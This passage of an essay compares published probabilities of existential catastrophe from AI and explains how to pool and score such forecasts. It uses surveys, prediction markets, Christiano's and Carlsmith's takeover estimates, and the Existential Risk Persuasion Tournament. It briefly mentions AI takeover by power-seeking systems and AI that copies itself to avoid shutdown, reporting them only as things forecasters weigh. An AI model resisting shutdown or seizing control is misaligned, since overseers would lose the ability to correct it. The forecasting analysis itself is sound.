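| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Neither median changed between the two surveys, although the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer. Faster progress apparently changed their views about when such machines would arrive, but not about how dangerous they would be. However, only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift could have failed to show up in the medians.

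Changing the wording had a larger effect. Mentioning human inability to control AI raised the median from 5% to 10%. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that this is backwards. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no one was necessarily inconsistent. The most likely explanation, from support theory, is that naming a specific cause brings to mind reasons to expect it.

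Adding a 100-year deadline to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either most researchers who worry about AI expect any disaster to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

In a fourth question from the same survey, researchers had to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%. This should have been at least as high as the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, because it was conditional on the dangerous technology arriving and the category was at least as broad. Asking about the bad outcome alongside good ones seems to have lowered the probability researchers gave it, just as asking about loss of control raised it.

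AI Impacts, which runs the survey, collected another round of answers in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. But the 2023 answers are still the usual standard of comparison. Two publications from 2026 report answers to nearly the same question from very different respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend an event on this subject are probably more worried than most, so the result is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

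Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the researchers' first question word for word. The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because their answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions. Kauk thinks they plausibly repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, polls or similar sources. Estimates rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. That pattern is harder to explain as repetition, although the more capable models may simply have absorbed more of what worried experts write.

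Forecasting platforms give lower numbers. On Metaculus, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, opened in 2017, stood at 1% in late 2025 with about 1,700 forecasters. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, opened in 2024, stood at 2% with 142 forecasters. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Extinction within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would almost certainly happen before 2100, so anyone who believed both figures would have to give AGI no more than an even chance of arriving in time. Rounding and differences between the two groups of forecasters could each explain part of the conflict.

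Growiec and Prettner report a more recent Metaculus figure, a mean of 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The figure covers near-extinction as well as extinction, which helps explain why it is higher than 1%. They also relay a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival will never be penalized for it.

### Comparing the figures

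| Estimate | What counts | Cause and condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity fails to survive | Any cause | Five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | Any cause | None given; "this century" in 2009 | At least 25% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Any cause | 100 years | 17% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI | 100 years | 10% |
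| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | Power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly damaged future | Any cause, once powerful AI exists | Ten years from its arrival | 46% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | AI | No fixed date | 22% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | AI | None given | 5% (median) |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | Extinction | Any cause | By 2100 | 1% |
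| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | Any cause | By 2100 | 5% (mean) |
| Kauk's language models, 2026 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | AI | None given | 10% (median) |

The choice of outcome can change a figure more than anything else in the table. Christiano's 46% falls to 20% if only the deaths of most people count, and it would fall further if everyone had to die. Part of the gap between Metaculus's 1% and Christiano's 46% therefore comes from measuring different outcomes, but estimates of the same outcome would still differ widely.

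Some papers use "catastrophe" for events much less severe than existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies "catastrophic" to harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery, and reserves "existential" for extinction, permanent disempowerment or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses an even lower threshold of harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would meet it. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of such harm within five years at 10% or more, but a scenario map should not list these estimates as odds of existential catastrophe.

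Counting only the risk from AI lowers Ord's estimate from 17% to 10%, and the 2026 Metaculus figure from 5% to about 3%. Assuming that advanced AI can be built raises an estimate. Carlsmith's original 5.1% includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems he describes by 2070. Dividing 5.1% by the remaining 65% gives a risk of about 8% if they can be built. Someone who says "the risk is 5%" may therefore agree completely with someone who says "if we build it, the risk is 8%".

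Finally, the estimates differ in whether they allow for what people will do about the danger. Christiano's do. He told readers that with no effort to prevent a takeover, the chance that AI systems built by people would take over might be about 50% instead of 15%. Ord also allowed for a serious response to growing risks, and wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. The Harvard question included the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which may have led some of the audience to imagine a world without precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives separate estimates for the two cases. Under business as usual, 18 risks were at 10% or more, and in a scenario with practical precautions, five stayed above 10%. The estimates in a scenario map should include the precautions people will probably take, because the map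 is about what will happen. An estimate that assumes no precautions is useful to a government as a warning, but it describes only one possible future.

Adjusting for these differences can remove most of an apparent disagreement. Christiano's 46% is nine times Carlsmith's original 5%. But Carlsmith considered only AI that seizes power, so the closest counterpart is Christiano's 22% for takeover. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If he still put premise 1 at 65%, that implies a risk of more than 15% once the systems are feasible. Christiano's 22% is less than 1.5 times that figure, and Carlsmith's 2070 deadline may explain some of the remaining difference.

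Ord's 17% needs the least adjustment for a map that ends in 2100, counts every kind of existential catastrophe, and allows for likely precautions, because its period runs only about twenty years longer. Christiano's 46% becomes 41% if powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2090. The researchers' median of 5% would rise slightly if it included causes other than AI. The adjusted range is about 5% to 40%. The higher estimates come from people who work on these risks, and Carlsmith admits that his friends and colleagues are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about them. But the researchers at the lower end have no special skill in forecasting, and their answers changed with the wording of the question.

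### Equal totals and different futures

Two people who agree on the total may still expect very different centuries. Growiec and Prettner show this with four questions, each of which assumes the answers before it. Will transformative AI arrive, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people (*p*₁)? Will AI then take over the most important decisions, with no way for humans to interfere (*p*₂)? Will its goals conflict with human flourishing (*p*₃)? If its goals are good at first, will it be unable to correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄)? Doom follows from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong:

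*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The table uses three of their illustrative scenarios, and each outcome's probability is calculated from the scenario's inputs. They matched the scenarios to totals published by well-known people, but warn that the four inputs are their own guesses, not those people's views.

| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Benign takeover | Doom |
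|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

The totals are all between 15% and 20%. Raising the third view's last input from 10% to 15% would bring its total to 18.8%, almost the same as the first view's, although the two differ at every step. The agnostic's most likely future is that transformative AI never arrives. Someone who holds the second view expects powerful AI that people still control. On the third view, AI will probably run the world and run it well, an outcome Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia" because they expect it to bring explosive economic growth.

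These people should also react differently to news. If transformative AI arrived next year, the agnostic's probability of doom would double to 37.5%, while the other two would not change theirs. A ban that made takeover impossible would reduce every probability of doom in the table to zero. But the second person would also lose a 10.5% chance of cornucopia, and the third a 65% chance, so the third might well oppose the ban.

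People can also reach the same low estimate for different reasons. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement and expects advances that need new ideas to keep coming from humans for the foreseeable future. Klainerman gives no probability, but a reader convinced by this argument might put the odds of existential catastrophe at 5% because they think transformative AI will probably never arrive. Another reader might also say 5%, but because they think people will probably keep control of it. Given how fast AI progressed in 2026, the first reader's estimate is much less secure than the second's.

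The formula assigns no existential risk from AI to worlds without a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Christiano assigns 78 percentage points to worlds where AI does not take over, and 24 of those points, about 31%, still end in ruin, making up more than half of his 46-point total for ruin. If the same 31% applied to the middle column for AI without takeover, the total for Machines of Loving Grace would rise from 19.5% to 41%, but the total for Grok Will Know Better would rise only from 15% to 21%.

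Even the meaning of "doom" depends on a value judgement. Growiec and Prettner count a permanent takeover by benevolent AI as the best outcome. Kulveit and colleagues count any permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, every takeover is doom, and the three totals in the table become 25%, 30% and 80%.

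## Pooling several people's odds and scoring them

Even after adjustments for wording, the published odds of existential catastrophe range from about 5% to 40%. A mapmaker who asks several people will get a similar spread for most scenarios and needs a rule for combining their answers into one figure for each. Unlike the pooled odds for a single yes-or-no question, the figures on a map also have to add up to 100% across the scenarios.

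### Three ways to average

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each split 100% probability among four scenarios for the period to 2100. In one, "slow machines", designed machines reach human level first but then improve at an ordinary pace.

| Case | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct singularity | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.6% |
| Slow machines | 35% | 40% | 20% | 31.7% | 35% | 30.9% |
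| Emulation or enhancement first | 5% | 10% | 5% | 6.7% | 5% | 6.3% |
| None of these | 10% | 20% | 65% | 31.7% | 20% | 27.1% |
| Sum (before rounding) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 91% |

The last column uses the average behind Froolow's headline figure. For a direct singularity, the three people's odds in favour are 1, 3/7 and 1/9. The cube root of their product gives pooled odds of about 0.36, equivalent to a probability of 26.6%.

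The medians add up to only 90% because each is the middle answer in its own row, regardless of how far away the other answers are. Cleo's 65% for "none of these" affects that row's median no more than 21% would. Dividing every median by 0.9 brings the total back to 100%, but most of the missing points go to the rows that were already large, whether or not anyone thought they belonged there.

Medians can also give a different total when the mapmaker merges rows. The chance that designed machines reach human level first is the sum of the top two rows, which is 85% for Ana, 70% for Ben and 30% for Cleo. The median of those sums is 70%, but the medians of the two separate rows add up to 65%. The mean is 61.7% either way.

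The three rules differ most when someone is very confident. The next table changes only Cleo's figure for a direct singularity.

| Cleo's figure | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 26.7% | 30% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.6% |
| 99.99% | 60% | 50% | 94.2% |

One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the chance that a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 0.0001%, and would have said zero if that were allowed. Pooling that answer with one of 20% gives 10% by the mean and 0.05% by the geometric mean of odds. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were.

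The geometric mean still has the advantage of handling new evidence consistently. Suppose two people give a case 50% and 10%, and both then learn something nine times as likely if the case is true as if it is false. Their figures become 90% and 50%. The geometric mean of their odds goes from 25% to 75%, the same change one person starting at 25% would make. The mean goes from 30% to 70%, but one person starting at 30% would have reached 79%. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI trends, also found in 2021 that the geometric mean scored better than the mean on Metaculus's settled yes-or-no questions. Those were mostly short-range questions, though, on which extreme answers often reflect real knowledge, and nobody knows enough about 2100 to justify a figure like 0.0001%.

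For a scenario map, the mean seems the best default. The scenarios' means always sum to 100%, don't depend on how the mapmaker groups the rows, and equal the fair ticket prices for someone who thinks each person is equally likely to be right. But the mean hides disagreement. A mean of 30% could come from three people who all said 30% or three who said 5%, 5% and 80%, so the individual answers belong beside it.

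### Three groups that weighted the same scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published a shortened version of the results in 2021. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among the ways it might have happened:

- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world ("Superintelligence")
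- many systems that accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically together
- systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence
- a war that AI made possible or worse
- deliberate misuse
- any other scenario

The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". They sum to between 70% and 82.5%, so the shortfall in the invented table also occurs in real data. The survey shows the merging problem too. The median respondent gave the top three scenarios 50% in total, but the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

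The mean for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six options would give, and the mean for "other" was 25%. Individual researchers had strong opinions that mostly cancelled out in these averages. Almost two thirds of them gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The researchers also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

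These figures divide up the probability of an AI catastrophe, so if someone puts that probability at 10%, a scenario with a 15% share gets 1.5 percentage points on their map. The 20% for "other" is useful to anyone deciding how much probability to leave for unlisted scenarios, because it comes from specialists who had just read five scenarios prominent in their own field.

Metaculus collects odds on a wider set of futures, Aaronson and Barak's five AI worlds. Aaronson and Barak deliberately gave no probabilities for these worlds, and thought humanity could move from one to another. Forecasters have supplied odds since January 2024 in Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which is due to settle in 2050. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has two markets on the same five worlds, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and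 *Which AI future will we get?*. Both settle in 2150.

| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | *Which Scott Aaronson AI world* | *Which AI future* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI has no huge impact | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama: great advances, civilisation recognisable | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia: great harm, civilisation recognisable | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia: autonomous AI acts like benevolent gods | 20% | 38% | 19% |
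| Paperclipalypse: extinction or similar | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

The Metaculus odds have been fairly stable. AI-Fizzle was at 14.1% with 220 forecasters. In the latest available figures, from 2025 with 245 forecasters, Futurama was at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, which leaves 26% for the other two scenarios together.

The different end dates could explain part of the gap between Metaculus and Manifold, but not why extinction is at 7% in one market and 30% in another on the same site with the same worlds and end date. Traders in either market have little reason to correct that second gap. According to the 7% market's own description, 2150 is too late for anyone betting for profit. The creator of the other market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use its final odds as a guide when settling it, so traders there are partly betting on what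 other traders will think.

The third group is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts every month, along with the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator that can draft a publishable novel and load a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people and do years of research in months or less.

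On average, the experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14%, and the public gave it 26%. Murphy and colleagues reported means here instead of their usual medians so that the figures would sum to 100%.

At first, the institute also reported the answers as probabilities. But respondents had estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. Someone certain that 70% of the panel will choose "moderate" and 30% "rapid" would answer 30% for rapid, yet see almost no chance that most panelists will choose it. After readers objected, the institute changed the wording. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That figure can be read as the chance that a panelist picked at random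 in 2030 will choose "rapid", but it isn't the probability of a rapid world.

Bouchard (2025) also objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, that no option described progress slower than the slow scenario. The institute replied that "best match" covers worlds beyond either end of the scale. This makes the list complete, but people who expect AI to stall give the same answer as those who expect steady modest gains.

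The Forecasting Research Institute used the same scenarios again in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), in which economists gave 47% to the moderate scenario and 14% to the rapid one. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that economists gave the slow scenario 39%, AI experts 38%, superforecasters 45% and the public 41%. The groups were not the same as before, and this time the economists, at least, gave the probability that each scenario would be the best match, so the rise from 28% to 38% among AI experts is weak evidence that their doubt has grown. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave 3% to the slow scenario and 48% and 49% to the other two. In a group of 60, replacing an answer of 45% with one of 3% lowers the mean by only 0.7 points, so even a very unusual view barely shows in the average.

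The slow scenario's odds look too high now. In it, genuine scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs, but in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The scenario's description of household robots that need occasional human help could still be accurate in 2030. The panelists will then have to decide how much each part counts.

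### Scoring a map

Once a case has come true, a scoring rule turns each person's odds into a grade. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. For a map with several cases,

Brier score = sum over all cases of (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability for case *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 for the case that happened and 0 for the rest. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The logarithmic score is simply ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the person gave to the case that happened. Zero is again perfect, and worse scores are more negative.

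If slow machines come true, Ana's Brier score is 0.50² + (0.35 − 1)² + 0.05² + 0.10², or 0.685. The table also shows the scores if none of the technologies arrives.

| | Brier, slow machines | Log, slow machines | Brier, none | Log, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.685 | −1.05 | 1.185 | −2.30 |
| Ben | 0.500 | −0.92 | 0.900 | −1.61 |
| Cleo | 1.075 | −1.61 | 0.175 | −0.43 |
| Mean of the three | 0.662 | −1.15 | 0.662 | −1.15 |
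| 25% for every case | 0.750 | −1.39 | 0.750 | −1.39 |

The mean does better than the average of the three people's own Brier scores, which is 0.753 for both outcomes. Under both rules, the mean always does at least as well as the average of the individual scores. A mapmaker who can't tell which adviser is best will therefore do at least as well on average by pooling them as by picking one at random.

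Both rules reward people for reporting the odds they believe. If someone believes a yes-or-no event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better, and exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.60. A simpler rule that scored people by the distance between their answer and the outcome would encourage exaggeration, since the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

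The Brier and logarithmic rules score very small probabilities differently. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another 0.01%, their Brier scores are 1.96 and 2.00, almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative for catastrophes, where people disagree by factors of a hundred, but it gives anyone who said 0% a score of minus infinity if the event happens.

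### Why one outcome says little

Ben gave the slow machines scenario a 40% chance and Cleo gave it 20%. If it came true, someone who had trusted both equally should then trust Ben twice as much as Cleo. That is weak evidence, and nobody would have it until 2100. Telling skilled forecasters apart usually takes many questions. Suppose there are many unrelated events, each with a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% for all of them while another says 60%. On average, it would take about 140 events for the results to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1.

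In the 2011 Oxford poll on human-level machine intelligence, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. Answers ran from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5%. Watson won, so the Brier scores were 0.02 for the most confident person, 0.25 for the median and 0.98 for the most doubtful person. One quiz result is too little evidence for deciding whose date for human-level intelligence to believe.

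Extinction forecasts are harder still to score, since nobody would be left to penalise a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival. Survival is also poor evidence about who was right. If one person puts the chance of extinction within a century at 1% and another at 6%, a century of survival favours the first by 99 to 94. It would take 58 separate centuries of survival to favour the first by 20 to 1.

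One workaround is to reward people for predicting what others will say. LEAP plans to use a method of this kind to collect its December 2030 verdict. The reward can give people a reason to be careful, but it favors agreement, so a group that shares a mistake would score well.

### What dated intermediate events can add

The better solution is to find events that will be settled soon and that have different odds on the rival maps. Suppose one person gives a direct singularity 70% and another gives it 10%. The first also gives an 80% chance that AI will lead nearly all the research at a major AI company by 2029, and the second gives 20%. If that happens, someone who had trusted them equally should now weight them 80 to 20, which raises the pooled probability of a singularity from 40% to 58%. If both had given the event about 80%, the weights would have stayed about equal.

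LEAP has started to connect near-term forecasts with long-term ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that, before 2100, AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, assuming slow AI progress to 2030. Assuming rapid progress, the figure was 10%. The panel's verdict in 2030 on the pace of progress will indicate which figure to use, but it won't show whether either is right.

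Someone still has to decide whether an event has occurred, and the decision can depend on small details of wording. The median expert in that survey gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only initial releases.

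The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises a similar difficulty. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, with 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so if the forecast is scored on whether AI solved a problem, the 10% gets a Brier score of 1.62. But the question is resolved using reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize. Several of the doubters had based their low answers on that delay. If the institute makes no statement in time, people who wrongly doubted that AI would solve a problem will still score well.

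### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to pool and compare long-range catastrophe odds took place in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win money for persuading others as well as for their forecasts.

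The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Few people had changed their minds after months of argument.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group's final estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their estimates closer. The best question they found was whether independent testers would report that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. This makes it less likely that intermediate events will settle the matter quickly. It also suggests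 that the two groups differed mainly in their general expectations about how the world responds to danger, which no single test of AI can change.

It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. An Astral Codex Ten reader discussing the tournament compared experts to stock pickers, who know far more about companies than other people but do no better than chance. The reader conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because other investors copy a good stock picker until the advantage disappears, which doesn't happen with extinction forecasts.

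In 2025, the institute graded the tournament's near-term questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, giving those forecasts Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

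The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. A reader who had trusted both groups equally on extinction would start at 3.5%, the average of the experts' 6% and the other group's 1%. Weighting the experts 3.7 to 1 would raise this to about 5%. Even that small change assumes that people who are better at predicting AI's speed are also better at predicting its dangers, and the grading found no clear link between participants' near-term accuracy and how much long-run risk they saw. For a map that ends in 2100, the graded questions are therefore good evidence that the tournament's participants expected human-level machines too late, but poor evidence about what happens afterwards.

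### Track records of AI forecasters

Forecasters still often underestimated AI after the tournament. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest programming task AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

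Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

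Some forecasts erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a detailed April 2025 scenario of rapid progress, has so far turned out too fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, estimates that reality is moving at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. At that rate, an event predicted to take two years would take 27 to 34 months. The team graded its own work, and the scenario's hardest predictions are still to come.

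All of these results come from an 18-month period in which AI progressed unusually fast. Anyone who expected rapid progress, whether from insight or habitual optimism, would have scored well. A long plateau would reverse the rankings, and these results can't show how the same people would do in one.

An older sample, in Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), contains 95 predictions, published over six decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made. Experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and the then-current predictions were much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the predictions showed little sign of expertise.

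That conclusion was fair in 2012, but human-level AI had not arrived, so every prediction in the sample either had failed or was still open. A prediction made in 2010 that it was 15 to 25 years away points to 2025 to 2035, which overlaps with the dates that forecasters gave in 2026. If those dates are correct, the most recent predictions in the sample will turn out to have been accurate, though perhaps only because the same guess, repeated for long enough, eventually comes true. The sample shows that a confident date from one expert deserves little weight. It doesn't show how often events given a 50% chance happened, because most of the predictions came without probabilities.

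### Two readings of the futurists' record

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether past failures were a good reason to ignore forecasts decades ahead. He paid a research group to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he judged that Asimov had done quite well and Heinlein badly, with Clarke in between. He concluded that the record gave no strong reason to give up on long-range forecasting, though he didn't claim it proved that anyone could forecast reliably.

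The programmer Dan Luu replied the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He chose well-known professional futurists and graded more strictly. Of the predictions precise enough to judge, he rated 7% of Ray Kurzweil's as correct, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. People with detailed knowledge of an industry did far better, while the futurists tended to extend a favourite trend into fields they didn't know. Luu also thought the grading Karnofsky relied on was too generous.

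The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different people, graded by different standards. Neither percentage means much unless we know how bold the predictions were. Someone who gives each of 100 surprising inventions a 10% chance and gets seven right is forecasting well, while someone who gets half of their safe guesses right may know nothing. Kurzweil presented his predictions as likely, so 7% is a serious failure.

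Luu's sample is a reason to be wary of scenario maps for 2100 by people who apply one trend to everything. Karnofsky's shows that some people have foreseen some changes decades ahead. Both samples cover separate inventions and social changes, most of them predicted to happen within about fifty years, and neither includes a forecaster who divided 100% among complete futures. There is no graded record of scenario maps over a century.

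AI systems may soon supply longer track records on near-term forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. A mapmaker could ask an AI forecaster for odds on hundreds of intermediate events at little cost, and score its forecasts as the outcomes become known. Researchers do not yet know how much its accuracy declines on less usual questions, such as the conditional ones that make up most of a scenario map.

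## Whether to attach numbers at all

An organisation can prepare for the future without assigning odds. Pierre Wack began developing scenarios for planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and the oil crisis two years later made the method popular with other large firms. Planners typically write two or three plausible but uncomfortable stories and ask how the company would cope in each. Many leave out probabilities because managers who see them tend to prepare only for the most likely story. The evidence that scenario planning works is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from Shell.

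Even Shell's planners found that judgements of likelihood, mostly in words, were a key part of explaining the stories to their audience, according to Schenk and Lensink (2007) in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*.

### Ten futures for AI, without odds

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applied the method to advanced AI. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The stated purpose is to let policymakers test a policy against all of them.

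CFG started with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It then revised the drafts with 20 outside experts. In response to their comments, it gave the arms-race scenario, which had ended in acute conflict, a second ending in which rival powers settle into a long standoff.

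The team considered adding likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it rather than about which was most probable.

The team still considered likelihood when making the list, since one reason it discarded combinations was that they were "implausible". It also left out a case it considered plausible, in which powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It made this choice because misuse matters more to policymakers. A reader who gives each of the ten endings a 10% chance would therefore be treating an editorial choice as a forecast.

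The effect can be large. CFG dropped combinations with an arms race but no automated research, and those with neither automated research nor a dependable way to make advanced AI share its developers' goals. These two rules alone cut the 512 combinations to 320 and raise the share with automated research from 50% to 80%.

A stress test doesn't need odds, because it only requires that the scenarios be varied. Odds matter when a government has to divide a budget among the scenarios, or when the evidence changes. In the "Plateau" scenario, for example, AI capabilities have largely levelled off by late 2026. That has not happened, but a list without odds can't show that this scenario has become less likely.

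### The case against extinction odds

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, object specifically to numbers for the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody has shown why a government should rely on anyone's odds of extinction.

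An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with a reference class, such as past drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether people can build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

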